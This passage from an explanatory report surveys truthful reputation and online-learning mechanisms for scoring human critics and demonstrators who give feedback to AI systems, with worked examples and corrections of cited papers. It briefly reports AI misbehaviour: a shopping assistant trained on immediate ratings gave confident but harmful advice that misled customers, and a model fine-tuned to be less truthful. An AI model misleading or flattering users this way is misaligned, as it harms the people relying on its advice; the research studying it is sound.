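1. His share starts at 1/N and can never exceed 1. In each round it is multiplied by 1 − α × (L − A), so the product of all T factors is at most N.
2. If α is at most 1/2, the logarithm of each factor is at least −α × (L − A) − α² × (L − A)². Since L and A both lie between 0 and 1, the last square is at most 1.
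3. Adding up the logarithms over T rounds gives α × Σ(A − L) − α²T ≤ ln N. The sum Σ(A − L) is the regret of a system that follows one provider chosen at random according to the shares.

Dividing by α gives

regret ≤ ln N / α + αT

With the best step size, α = √(ln N / T), this becomes the earlier bound of 2 × √(T ln N). For five providers and 500 rounds, α is 0.057 and the regret is at most 57. The same bound applies to a system that averages the reports.

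This guarantee is more useful when the mechanism is honest. The bound compares the system with the best reports, and if the system encourages lies, even the best reports may be bad. Under the Weighted-Score Update, providers who look one round ahead report what they believe, so the bound compares the system with what the best provider actually knows.

A platform could put the rule into Hao and Duan's loop by replacing only the last calculation of each round, which would add almost no computation. Hao and Duan cite Freeman and colleagues' paper but group it with schemes that rely on payments, work only offline or lack a guarantee of vanishing regret. The Weighted-Score Update has none of these limitations. Hao and Duan didn't include it in their experiments.

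If the system averages reports and measures squared error, the repair gives up the much smaller regret bound of a well-tuned Hedge. Freeman and colleagues could not show that a truthful rule can match that bound, and they list this as an open question.

### A test on football forecasts

Freeman and colleagues tested their update on a forecasting game run by FiveThirtyEight, in which visitors to the site stated the probability that a team would win its next American football match. In the 2018–2019 season, only 302 of the 15,702 participants forecast all 267 matches. The following season, 375 of 15,140 forecast every match. For each group size, they drew ten random groups from the participants who forecast every match and ran every algorithm 50 times on each group.

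The Weighted-Score Update had almost the same regret as the standard update in both seasons, whether the system picked one forecaster or averaged their forecasts. The formulas predict this, because the recommended α for five forecasters and 267 matches is about 0.08, and the two rules hardly differ at that step size. Hedge did better than both.

These results show that the repaired update performs almost as well as the standard one. They don't show that it makes people more honest, because every algorithm received the same recorded forecasts. Freeman and colleagues point out that real forecasters might have misreported under the standard update and made its predictions worse. That effect would probably have been hard to detect, because the profitable lies are so small at this step size.

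The recorded forecasts may not have been honest either. FiveThirtyEight published a leaderboard of the most accurate players, and a prize for rank encourages gambling even if the site calculates the scores with a proper loss. Suppose two players both believe the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.6, and the one with the lower loss in the next match takes first place. If both report 0.6, they tie, and each has an even chance of winning. A player who reports 0.61 wins whenever the outcome is 1, which he expects to happen 60% of the time. If his rival anticipates this and reports 0.62, the first player should report 0.63, and so on until both report 1.

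Other forecasting contests use such prizes. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting contest sponsored by the US government, rewarded its top 2% of forecasters with perks such as paid conference travel. A platform that gives its best-rated critics a bonus would create the same incentive, even if it chose the loss and the update rule carefully.

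## Providers who plan ahead, and systems that consult one provider at a time

The Weighted-Score Update rewards honesty if a provider plans only one round ahead and the system sees every provider's report. In practice, providers may care about their reputation for years, and a system may be able to consult only one provider per question.

### Why honesty may not pay over several rounds

The worker in Hao and Duan's model cares about his weights in all T rounds, but their proof that he will be honest covers only his weight in the next round. They assert that any lie also lowers all his later weights. This follows if he thinks the rounds are unrelated, because each later weight is the next round's weight multiplied by factors that have nothing to do with the current question, but not if he can use the current outcome to predict how well he will do later.

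Suppose Carl has a new theory about traffic and gives it a 50% chance of being right. Today's outcome will settle the matter. If it is 1, the theory is right and he will lose 0.1 per round for the next 100 rounds. If it is 0, he will lose 0.25 per round. With α = 0.05, his weights over those rounds will add up to about 79 times his next weight in the first case and 57 times in the second. Weight is therefore worth more to him if the outcome is 1, and he should try harder to do well in that case. His best report satisfies

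odds(p) = odds(b) × V₁ / V₀

where V₁ and V₀ are the two multiples. He should report 0.58 although he believes 0.5. This raises his expected total by only about 0.03%, but the lie is about twenty times as large as the one that a concern for shares produced at the same step size in the earlier example.

If providers care about their shares, a small incentive to lie remains even when the rounds are unrelated. Freeman and colleagues show this for their own Weighted-Score Update with two providers and two rounds. Suppose Anna and Ben start with equal shares. Anna believes 0.7 in the first round and 0.6 in the second, while Ben reports 0.4 and then 0. In the second round, Anna expects her loss to be 0.36 lower than Ben's, so she expects her share π to grow by α × π × (1 − π) × 0.36. This gain is largest when π is one half, so she wants to enter the second round with a share close to that. She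 can make this more likely by moving her first report slightly towards the middle, which reduces both her gain if the outcome is 1 and her loss if it is 0.

Her best first report is about 0.7 − 0.023α². When α = 0.5, that report is 0.694 and increases her expected share by four millionths. When α = 0.1, the gain is about a billionth. Freeman and colleagues calculate that reporting 0.699 benefits her when α is above 0.07. The correct threshold is about 0.15, but some smaller lie benefits her at any step size α. Freeman and colleagues do not settle whether other situations create larger incentives to lie.

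### Drawing lots for every past round

Both problems arise because one round's result changes what later results are worth. Freeman and colleagues' ELF-X algorithm removes the second problem by scoring each round separately. It adapts a forecasting competition that Witkowski and colleagues designed to award a single prize. Before each new round, the system holds one lottery for every past round. A provider wins a given lottery with probability

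(1 − L + average loss) / N

where L is his loss in that round and the average covers all N providers equally. The system then consults whoever has won the most lotteries, and breaks ties at random.

In the traffic example when Carl is honest, the losses are 0.01 for Anna, 0.16 for Carl and 0.64 for Ben, and the average is 0.27. Anna wins that round's lottery with probability 0.42, Carl with 0.37 and Ben with 0.21.

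Honesty gives a provider the best chance of being consulted at any later date. If the winners of all other lotteries are held fixed, winning one more can only help him, and a rival's win can only hurt him. By his own beliefs, an honest report maximises his chance of winning that lottery and minimises each rival's chance. The same argument applies to every round.

The original competition used the average loss of the *other* providers, which can work very badly in online learning. If two critics always report 0 or 1 and always disagree, the one who was right is certain to win the lottery. The system then follows the current leader, and an unlucky sequence of outcomes can make each leader wrong in the next round. Under ELF-X, the critic who was right wins with probability 3/4, so some randomness remains.

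Freeman and colleagues could not prove that ELF-X's regret per round vanishes. It appeared to decline on the football forecasts, especially with five forecasters, but ELF-X did worse than the Weighted-Score Update, particularly in large groups. They recommend the Weighted-Score Update even for providers who plan ahead, because the lies that benefit a provider under it are very small in their examples.

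ELF-X did better in a simulation with 50 experts and 2,500 rounds in which the best group of experts changed halfway. Because it had been slower than the other algorithms to settle on the first group, it briefly had an advantage after the change. The version that averages the reports had the lowest regret.

### Settling for almost honest reports

A system may not need its experts to be exactly honest. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) summarises a 2021 result by Frongillo and colleagues on experts who value their chance of being chosen in any or all later rounds. The result concerns "follow the regularised leader", an algorithm that chooses shares by balancing low past losses against a penalty for concentrating on a few experts. With the usual entropy penalty, this algorithm is Hedge. Its regret is of order √(T ln N), and a report that differs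 from an expert's belief by more than order 1/√T is always worse for the expert than some other report.

Lies of this size do little harm. If a report differs from the belief by d, its squared error differs from the belief's by at most 2d. Over T rounds, lies of order 1/√T therefore change a provider's total loss by order √T, which is no larger than the order of the system's existing regret. The result doesn't give the size of the lies for a particular T, but quadrupling the number of rounds halves the limit.

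Sadeghi and Fazel extend approximate truthfulness to systems that choose several experts at once. Their system adds random noise to each expert's total loss and picks the m experts with the lowest noisy totals. The system is approximately truthful with Laplace noise, which has relatively heavy tails, but not with Gaussian noise. Their guarantee covers experts who look one round ahead.

### Exact honesty at any horizon

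Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, argue that exact truthfulness is still useful in practice, because a provider who gains nothing from reporting strategically can spend his effort on better forecasts. They developed the first algorithm that is exactly truthful for providers who plan ahead and whose regret per round provably approaches zero. A provider in their model may care about the next round, the last round or any mixture of future rounds, and these preferences may change over time.

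Their algorithm, FPL-ELF, replaces the prizes of ELF-X with penalties. Before each new round, the system goes through every past round.

1. It picks one of the N providers at random as the candidate for a penalty point.
2. It gives the candidate a point with probability 1/2 + L/4, where L is his loss in that round. Nobody else can get a point for that round.
3. It adds up the points from all past rounds and consults the provider with the fewest. A small random number breaks ties.

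A lower loss always means a lower risk of a point, so honesty is the provider's unique best strategy. This result depends on having a single candidate in each draw. If the system drew points for everybody, one outcome would affect both a provider and his rivals, and he would again care more about the outcomes that hurt them. With one candidate, his report matters only in draws where his rivals can't get a point.

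The drawback is slow learning, because each draw uses only one provider's loss. The table shows how likely each system is to consult Anna if the losses in the traffic example recur in every round.

| | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted-Score Update (α = 0.1) | 82% | over 99.9% |
| ELF-X | 71% | 96% |
| FPL-ELF | 52% | 75% |

Komiyama and colleagues prove that the regret of FPL-ELF is at most of order √(TN) × log T when there are at least as many rounds as providers. The best possible order without incentives is √(T ln N). With 50 providers, √N is 7.1 while √(ln N) is 2.0, so requiring exact honesty adds a lot of regret in large groups. The researchers suspect that no truthful algorithm can avoid the factor √N, but they have not proved it. They think the log T factor comes from their analysis rather than from the algorithm's actual regret.

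The guarantee requires each provider to believe that the rounds are independent, both in their outcomes and in what the other providers will report. Carl's untested theory breaks this condition, so he could still gain by lying. The regret bound also assumes that nothing the system does affects the outcomes or the providers' beliefs. This is plausible for road traffic, but less so when critics judge responses from a language model that has learned from their earlier reports.

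### Estimating losses the system doesn't see

All these methods need a report from every provider in every round. Hao and Duan point out that this can be too burdensome when each answer uses a worker's time, phone battery and data connection. If the system consults only one provider per round, it learns only that provider's loss, and it learns most about the providers it already rates highly.

Importance weighting corrects for this. The system divides the consulted provider's loss by the probability of choosing him, and counts everybody else's loss as zero. Suppose it consults Ben with probability 0.1 and his loss is 0.64. His estimated loss is 6.4 when the system consults him and zero otherwise. The average estimate is 0.1 × 6.4 = 0.64, his true loss.

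EXP3, the standard algorithm for this setting, uses the estimate in Hedge's formula, multiplying the consulted provider's weight by e^(−α × estimated loss). Its regret is of order √(TN ln N) if everyone is honest. Hao and Duan prove that it isn't truthful. It has the same flaw as Hedge, but the flaw is larger because dividing the loss by the provider's probability of being chosen raises the effective step size to α divided by that probability.

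With α = 0.05 and a belief of 0.6, a provider under full feedback maximises his expected weight by reporting 0.602. Under EXP3, his best report is 0.63 if the system consults him 10% of the time, and 0.93 if it consults him 2% of the time. The providers EXP3 consults least often therefore have the strongest incentive to exaggerate.

### Truthful rules for one report at a time

The remedy is again an update that is a straight-line function of the loss. Freeman and colleagues put the estimated losses into the Weighted-Score Update, but an estimate such as 6.4 could push a share below zero. Their algorithm WSU-UX therefore sometimes ignores the shares. It consults a provider with probability

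(1 − γ) × π + γ / N

where γ is the fraction of choices it makes completely at random. This puts a limit on the estimated losses, and the shares remain valid if α is at most γ / (2N). Providers can't influence the random part, so honesty remains their best strategy for the next round.

The regret of WSU-UX is at most 2 × (4T)^(2/3) × (N ln N)^(1/3). The exponent of 2/3 on T comes from a trade-off between two sources of regret. Random choices add up to γT. But if γ is small and the best provider starts badly, the system may rarely consult him afterwards, and its estimates of his loss become erratic. This adds at most αNT / γ. With five providers, the bound becomes informative, falling below 0.25 per round, only after about 66,000 rounds, compared with 116 when the system sees everyone's reports.

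On the football forecasts, WSU-UX did only slightly worse than EXP3, so Freeman and colleagues asked whether a better proof could lower the bound. Zimmert and Marinov (2024) state in *Incentive-compatible Bandits* that it can't, because in the worst case the regret of WSU-UX grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) for any choice of α and γ.

They also explain the cause and repair it. A rarely consulted provider takes his penalties in large lumps, and lumps do more damage under a multiplicative rule. One cut of 50% leaves 0.5 of a share, while five cuts of 10% leave 0.59. The provider's share therefore falls faster than his accuracy deserves. Zimmert and Marinov multiply his loss by

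1 − α / (probability of consulting him)

before the system computes the estimate. With α = 0.02, this reduces the loss by 20% for someone the system consults 10% of the time, and by 3% for someone it consults 70% of the time. A provider's current report doesn't affect the factor, so the rule stays truthful. The regret falls to the order of √(NT ln N), the same as for EXP3. Consulting one provider at a time therefore doesn't force a system to choose between this rate and next-round honesty.

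Their second algorithm, LB-Prod, doesn't divide by the probability. The consulted provider's share falls in proportion to his actual loss, and the system distributes the amount removed in proportion to the squares of the shares. Suppose Anna, Carl and Ben have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the system consults Ben, who has a loss of 0.64. With α = 0.1, his share falls by 0.0063, of which Anna gets 0.0058 and Carl 0.0005. The regret is at most of order √(NT log T), and with five providers the exact bound falls below 0.25 per round after about 6,000 rounds instead of 66,000. A third algorithm has regret of order log T when each provider's losses come from a fixed distribution and one provider is clearly best.

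Under these rules, honest reporting is a provider's best strategy only if he cares about the next round alone. For providers who plan ahead, Komiyama and colleagues adapt FPL-ELF by turning a random fraction ε of the rounds into tests. In a test round, the system consults a provider at random and records his loss. In all other rounds, it consults the provider with the fewest penalty points and records nothing. With N providers, T rounds and ε = (N/T)^(1/3), the regret is at most of order T^(2/3) × N^(1/3) × log T. For five providers and 500 rounds, ε is 0.22, which gives about 22 tests per provider.

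Ordinary rounds don't affect a provider's reputation, so a provider has a reason to give careful, honest answers only if the round might be a test. The platform therefore has to hide which rounds are tests.

### Hao and Duan's one-worker mechanism

Hao and Duan propose another rule for the same setting and claim regret of order √T. Every worker has a score s, which starts at 1, and a weight

w = (1 − β) × s + β

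The system consults each worker with a probability equal to his share π of the total weight. After the outcome, it updates only the consulted worker's score:

new s = s × (1 − α × L × (1 − α/π) / π)

The first parameter, β, is a floor that keeps every weight above zero, so the system occasionally returns to workers who have done badly. The second, α, is the step size. The bracket contains the same correction as Zimmert and Marinov's, although Hao and Duan don't cite them. They recommend β = 2 × √(N ln N / (7T)) and α = √(ln N / (7NT)). For five workers and 2,500 rounds, β is 0.043 and α is 0.0043.

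They simulated that case with the five workers from their full-feedback experiment. After 2,500 rounds, the system consulted the best worker with probability near 0.8, compared with the 0.79 predicted by the formulas. In a comparison with 50 workers, the regret per round fell towards zero for this mechanism but not for EXP3, expectation-maximisation or the median.

The simulation doesn't reveal a weakness in the system because its best worker is almost perfect. Scores can only fall and the floor is fixed, so if even the best worker makes mistakes, his score eventually drops below the floor and the system goes back to choosing almost at random. Suppose the best of five workers has an average loss of 0.09, like Anna when she is right nine times in ten, and the other four have an average loss of 0.25. With the recommended parameters for each length, the formulas give roughly these results.

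| Rounds T | Best worker's final score s | Floor β | Chance of consulting him at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.38 | 0.043 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.021 | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000000004 | 0.002 | 20% |

He would have the same 20% chance if the system chose workers at random. In the longest run, the floor determines the choices after about a quarter of the rounds, and the system then loses about 0.13 more per round than the best worker. The regret therefore grows in proportion to T, so the √T regret that Hao and Duan claim can't hold for the rule as printed. The first part of their proof bounds the regret of a system that chooses workers by their scores alone, but the actual system also applies the floor. WSU-UX avoids the problem because its shares always add up to 1 before it mixes in the random choices.

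Hao and Duan also tested the mechanism on the radio data, where it again had the highest win rate. But 20 rounds with one report each are too few to separate five workers. With the recommended parameters, a worker with an average loss of 0.5 would typically finish with more than 80% of a perfect worker's weight.

### Would a provider want the system to consult him?

In Hao and Duan's one-worker mechanism, only the consulted worker can lose weight, and nobody can gain any. A worker who wants a high weight should therefore prefer that the system ask somebody else. This doesn't contradict their claim about honest reports, because workers in their model can't refuse. On a real platform, however, a worker could ignore a request to protect his weight.

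Suppose the platform treats a refusal as if it had never asked. In the 2,500-round simulation, a worker who refused every question would keep his weight of 1, while the almost perfect worker would finish with 0.97. If the worst of the five did this, by the end the system would choose him about 46% of the time and get no answer. A worker could also answer only the questions he found easy, which would make him look more accurate than he is.

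WSU-UX and LB-Prod create the same incentive. In both, consulting a provider can only lower its share and raise the others'. Importance weighting doesn't help, because it makes the average penalty fair across rounds but still penalizes a provider each time it is consulted.

With squared error, the platform can solve this by recording a loss slightly above 0.25 for each refusal. An honest provider's expected loss is never more than 0.25, so answering honestly is always better than refusing, even for a provider who has no idea and reports 0.5.

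Another solution is to subtract 0.25 from every loss, so that a provider who knows something can expect to gain from answering. Zimmert and Marinov's theorem for LB-Prod allows losses between −1 and 1, so it still applies. Subtracting the same number from everybody's loss changes neither the regret nor the best report.

Payment can also change the incentive. In Komiyama and colleagues' model, a provider earns one dollar each time the system selects him, so he values his reputation because it brings him more work. The worker in Hao and Duan's model values the weight itself, even though in a system that consults one person at a time, a weight has no influence until its owner answers a question.

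## Scoring demonstrations, and outcomes that are late, noisy or missing

The honesty proofs for critics compare a report with an outcome r. They assume that the system observes r, that r is 0 or 1, and that the report doesn't affect r. Real outcomes often lack one of these properties, and some feedback has no outcome.

The condition that outcomes be 0 or 1 is the easiest to drop. If customers rate a response with one to five stars, the platform can rescale the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1 and keep the squared error. The provider then minimizes his expected loss by reporting the average rating he expects, so honesty is still his best strategy.

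### Facts and opinions as outcomes

Traffic sensors and software tests can provide facts to check feedback against. For example, a critic can state the probability that a program works, and a test suite can later show whether it does. But if such facts are easy to get and available immediately, the system hardly needs the critic. According to *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), developers train models for mathematics and coding directly on known answers, unit tests and formal checkers. Reputation scores are more useful when the platform can check the facts only later, or for only some of the answers.

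In their 2024 paper, Hao and Duan instead take the outcome from "customers' realized experience" with the deployed model. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes a method that learns from such data, including what customers do and the instructions they give the agent in conversation. But with this kind of outcome, a critic who wants a high weight has to predict customers' opinions. Suppose he is 90% sure that a response gives bad advice, but expects 70% of customers to prefer it because it sounds confident. His best report in its favour is 0.7, which is an honest forecast of customers' opinions but leaves out his belief that the advice is bad.

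Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how misleading first impressions can be. They trained two versions of a shopping assistant with 8 billion parameters, using a larger language model to play the customer and judge the advice. For one version, the larger model judged the advice right after the conversation. For the other, it first learned whether the purchase had met the customer's requirements. 200 people each used one of the versions in a simulated shop. They had to find, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could tell them which models had it. They rated the assistant when they had decided what to buy, and again after those who bought something had learned whether it was suitable.

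| | Version trained on immediate judgements | Version trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The benefit is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. People rated the two versions almost equally at first, although one did more harm than good. If a platform used the first rating as its outcome, a critic who spotted the bad advice would get no credit.

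Opinions also depend on whom the platform asks. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If the platform used that judgment as the outcome, the choice of panel would determine whether critics gained or lost reputation on almost one in five prompts.

Even a factual outcome can depend on the report if people act on the report. Suppose a navigation service relies on a single critic and warns drivers about Route A whenever he puts the chance of a jam at 0.5 or more. Drivers avoid the road when warned, so it stays clear, but they all take it when there is no warning, so it jams. Every report of 0.5 or more therefore turns out too high, and every lower report too low. The critic gets his lowest loss, 0.25, by always reporting exactly 0.5, whatever he knows about the traffic.

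### Waiting for a better outcome

Hao and Duan assume that each round's outcomes arrive before the next round begins. If they arrive three rounds late, the platform can keep four sets of weights and rotate through them. The first set handles rounds 1, 5, 9 and so on, so the outcomes from each of its rounds arrive before it is used again. With five providers and 500 rounds, each set covers 125 rounds and has a regret bound of about 28 under the Weighted-Score Update. The four bounds add up to 113, twice the bound without the delay. In general, a delay of d rounds multiplies the bound by √(d + 1).

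This may be a good trade if the early outcome is misleading, because more rounds don't correct a system that rewards the wrong thing. But delay also weakens the incentive to be honest, because a provider who expects to leave before the outcome arrives has no future weight to protect.

Liang and colleagues avoid waiting for real outcomes by having a language model simulate what happens after the advice. They argue that even a simulation with errors can remove the assistant's incentive to mislead, because the assistant's words don't influence those errors. A reputation system could also use simulated outcomes, but critics would then gain weight by predicting the simulator's output, including its mistakes.

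### When the record is sometimes wrong

Sensors fail and customers press the wrong button. Suppose the recorded outcome is the opposite of the true one with probability ε, independently of everything else. A provider with belief b then expects the record to show 1 with probability

(1 − ε) × b + ε × (1 − b) = b + ε × (1 − 2b)

This is his best report because the system compares it with the record. With ε = 0.1, he should report 0.82 when he believes 0.9, and 0.58 when he believes 0.6. The adjustment moves the report towards 0.5 by at most ε.

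Hao and Duan derive this formula and conclude that their mechanism copes well with noise. They state that misreporting raises a worker's total weight over all rounds by at most α × ε² × T, which is of order ε²√T with their recommended step size. For five workers, 500 rounds and ε = 0.1, the limit would be 0.27. But they count each round's gain only once in their proof, although a higher weight carries over into every later round. A worker whose belief is 0.9 in every round would collect a total weight of about 125 by always reporting 0.82, and about 120 by reporting honestly. The gain is only 4%, but it is almost 20 times their limit.

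They also prove that noise adds at most 2ε to the bound on regret per round. With ε = 0.1, this raises the bound for five workers and 500 rounds from 0.12 to 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 a system can guarantee by always reporting 0.5. If ε is 0.125 or more, the bound is uninformative however many rounds there are. Noise typically does much less damage than the bound allows. For example, if the right report is 0.9, a combined report of 0.82 adds only 0.0064 to the expected loss.

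Noise also makes providers harder to tell apart. When Anna is right nine times in ten and Carl six times in ten, and both report honestly, their average losses differ by 0.15. With ε = 0.1 the difference falls to 0.09, so the system needs about 1.7 times as many rounds to separate them. Noise can also reverse the ranking among the best providers. If two providers are always right, the one who reports 1 has an average loss of 0.10, and the one who reports 0.9 has a lower average loss of 0.09.

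If the platform knows ε, it can ask providers to forecast the record and then convert their reports into forecasts of the true outcome. With ε = 0.1, a report of 0.82 becomes (0.82 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.9. The platform must also know what kind of errors the record contains. Suppose a sensor misses a fifth of all traffic jams but never records a false one. A critic who believes the probability of a jam is 0.6 should then report 0.48, which makes him appear to think a jam is less likely than not. Customers who prefer flattering advice also cause one-sided errors, which Hao and Duan's proof doesn't cover.

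### What changes for demonstrators

A demonstrator drives the route or loads the dishwasher, and the system observes the result. The honesty proof for critics works because a critic can change only one part of his expected loss, (p − b)². The proof doesn't carry over to demonstrators, because a demonstration has no p to compare with b and the demonstrator's behaviour changes the outcome.

The system also learns less from each outcome when it scores demonstrators than when it scores critics. Once it has data on whether the road was congested, it can calculate the loss for every report a critic might have made. But when a demonstrator takes Route A, nobody knows how long Route B would have taken.

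The update rule still works, because the weights and the regret bound require only losses between 0 and 1. But the bound applies to a system that follows one demonstrator at a time, and the system needs every demonstrator's loss, or an estimate of it, in each round. Averaging demonstrations can be disastrous. If one driver passes a tree on the left and another on the right, the average of their paths hits the tree.

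The simplest loss is based on the return, the total reward a demonstration earns. A demonstrator who wants a high weight will then try to earn a high return, which may differ from showing what he thinks is right. Suppose a careful drive to school has a loss of 0.25, a fast one 0.15 and a crash 1. If the fast driver crashes once in 100 drives, his average loss is about 0.16, so he ends up with a higher weight than the careful driver. He has a 60% chance of completing his first 50 drives without a crash, so his record may not reveal the danger for a long time.

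The platform could make a crash count 1,000 times as much as the ten minutes the fast driver saves. But no loss can exceed 1, so the ten minutes would count only 0.001. With α = 0.05, a driver who saves ten minutes every day would need almost 14,000 drives to double his weight relative to that of an equally safe but slower driver.

Scoring demonstrators by return also favors those with easy assignments. Someone who drives on icy mornings will look less skilled than an equally skilled driver who drives in summer. The platform can subtract the average loss for similar mornings, which doesn't change the incentives as long as the demonstrator can't influence that average. Demonstrators may still gain by choosing the mornings on which they are unusually good.

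Another option is to score a demonstration by how much it improves the agent. This rewards good teaching, but the credit depends on the order of the demonstrations. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of its attempts. Anna's demonstration raises this to 70%, and Carl's equally good one then raises it to 72%. If Carl had gone first, he would have got 30 percentage points of credit and Anna 2. The platform could average over both orders and give each of them 16, but it would have to train the agent on every combination of demonstrations, and there are 1,024 combinations for ten demonstrators.

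Small improvements are also hard to measure. If the platform tests the agent 100 times before and after a lesson, chance alone typically changes the difference by about 6 percentage points, so the test couldn't reliably detect Carl's 2-point improvement. Preference data have a similar problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* points out that companies pool each annotator's work with other annotators' work and often with data from AI systems. It concludes that the finished model's performance provides almost no reliable information about any one annotator.

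Another weakness of this approach appears in Da Silva's rule for critics, which counts how often the robot improves but not by how much. Under such a rule, a demonstrator would score higher by spreading one lesson over three drives than by teaching it all at once.

Asking the demonstrator for a forecast as well doesn't restore the honesty proof, because a proper loss rewards honest forecasts only when the forecaster doesn't control the event. If he states the probability that his drive will take less than 25 minutes, he can report 0, drive slowly and have no loss.

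OpenAI judged demonstrators without using outcomes when it selected people to train InstructGPT, an early language model fine-tuned on human feedback. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the designers rated applicants' answers to sensitive prompts and calculated a "demonstration score". They also checked how often applicants agreed with them. This was a sensible test, since the designers openly wanted the model to follow their own preferences. But it measures how well a demonstrator's answers match the employer's preferences, and an applicant who knows those preferences can write to suit them.

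### Test questions with known answers

A platform without outcomes can create some by hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. It updates the weights only on these test questions. If a critic can't tell which questions are tests, honest reporting is his best strategy on every question.

The incentive becomes weaker as tests become rarer. With α = 0.1, a critic who believes 0.6 but reports 1 lowers his expected weight by 0.016 if every question is a test, and by only 0.0008 if one in 20 is. Critics who exchange notes may also learn to recognise the tests, so the platform has to keep writing new ones.

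Preference questions rarely have known answers, because people may reasonably disagree. The platform can use pairs in which one response is obviously better, but these mainly show whether a critic is paying attention. It can also have an expert check the critic's ordinary answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* calculates how many checks an ideal expert would need to recognise a critic who sometimes guesses. On three of four preference datasets, the expert would need between 100 and 500, because most of the choices were close. For a critic who answers 1,000 questions a week, weekly checks on this scale would cover 10% to 50% of the answers, and a company that can afford them could hire the experts to answer the questions instead.

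The paper proposes asking the same person some questions twice. Suppose a careful annotator repeats his answer 95% of the time, and someone who guesses repeats it half the time. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the questions then repeats his answer 86% of the time, 9 percentage points less than the careful one. The difference may be much smaller when an expert checks the answers. If careful people and the expert each prefer the same response with probability 0.75, a careful annotator agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time and the one who sometimes guesses agrees 60% of the time, a difference of only 2.5 points.

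Repeated questions detect guessing, but not a bad rule applied consistently. Someone who always chooses the longer response will give the same answers each time without reading the responses.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) describes a kind of test question that needs no expert. The system shows users two responses, one from a model known to be better than the other, and treats choosing the better model's response as a sign of careful judgement. This outcome is noisy because the better model doesn't always write the better response. If it does 80% of the time, a perfect judge passes 80% of the tests, while a user who recognises the better model's style and always chooses it passes all of them.

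### Predicting another person's report

Peer prediction doesn't need known answers, because it rewards a report for helping to predict what somebody else will report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005. Its central idea, as Witkowski (2012) explains in *Truthful Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, is that one person's observation should reveal something about another's.

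Suppose 10% of a language model's responses contain a serious flaw, and each critic's impression of a response is right 80% of the time. Two critics, Anna and Ben, will then each think they see a flaw in 26% of responses. The probability that Ben sees one is 38% if Anna does and 22% if she doesn't. Rewarding only agreement would give Anna a reason to keep quiet about flaws, since Ben will probably say "fine" in either case.

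Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a score that avoids this problem:

score = ln(probability of Ben's report given Anna's / probability of Ben's report without it)

If both say "flaw", Anna's score is ln(0.38 / 0.26) = 0.39. If both say "fine", her score is only 0.06, because Ben was likely to say "fine" anyway. If they disagree, it is −0.18. The table gives Anna's expected score when Ben is honest.

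| | Anna says "flaw" | Anna says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| She saw a flaw | 0.037 | −0.036 |
| She saw no flaw | −0.060 | 0.005 |

Honesty is better for her in both rows, even though nobody ever finds out whether the response was flawed. A platform could rescale the score to a loss between 0 and 1 and use that loss to update her weight.

However, Anna scores best by being honest only if Ben is honest too. If he says "flaw" about every response and the platform keeps using the probabilities above, Anna scores 0.39 every time by doing the same. Two honest critics average 0.013, so they would score 29 times as much by both saying "flaw" every time without reading the responses. Neither could then gain by being honest alone, which economists call an uninformative equilibrium.

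The platform can remove this reward by estimating the probabilities from what people actually report. If everybody always says "flaw", Ben's report is certain in advance, so Anna's score is ln 1 = 0. In Qiu and colleagues' method, a language model supplies the probabilities. They prove that no other equilibrium gives a higher score than the honest one when all participants start with the same beliefs about how their answers are related. If those beliefs differ, honest reporting remains an approximate equilibrium in a large and varied group.

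The proof assumes that a participant's report depends only on his own honest answer, but human critics can coordinate on anything they can all see. For example, if they all say "flaw" about the longer half of the responses, each critic's reports predict the others' perfectly and score ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Adding some test questions with known answers would make this strategy riskier.

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on language models, not on human annotators. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, which malicious fine-tuning had made less truthful, to prefer answers with high scores. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when a model with only 135 million parameters supplied the probabilities. The result is impressive given how much weaker the judge was than the model it scored, but it may not carry over to paid annotators, who have more opportunity to agree on a shortcut.

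The method also fails if people's experiences aren't related. Witkowski studies auction sites, where a buyer's experience depends on whether the seller chooses to cheat. He proves that honest feedback can't be secured in the basic version of this setting. If buyers already know how often the seller cheats, one buyer's bad experience doesn't help predict the next buyer's. Honesty becomes possible if buyers think there is a small chance that the seller always cooperates, because each experience then changes how likely they think that is. The problem of unrelated experiences doesn't arise when critics judge the same response, but it might when each judges a different conversation with a well-known model.

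### Agreement across opposing camps

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, uses the ratings of people who usually disagree. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, explain that the system fits all ratings to one formula:

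rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + rater's viewpoint × note's slant

The system publishes a note as helpful only if its score is high enough. Suppose 1 stands for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", the overall average is 0.5, and two camps of equally generous raters have viewpoints of 1 and −1. Everyone in the first camp likes note A and nobody in the second does. A slant of 0.5 explains these ratings completely, so the note's score is 0. In each camp, 80% of raters like note B, so it has no slant and a score of 0.3. If the first camp supplies 90% of the ratings, note A has a higher plain average than note B (0.9 against 0.8), but the formula still gives note B the higher score.

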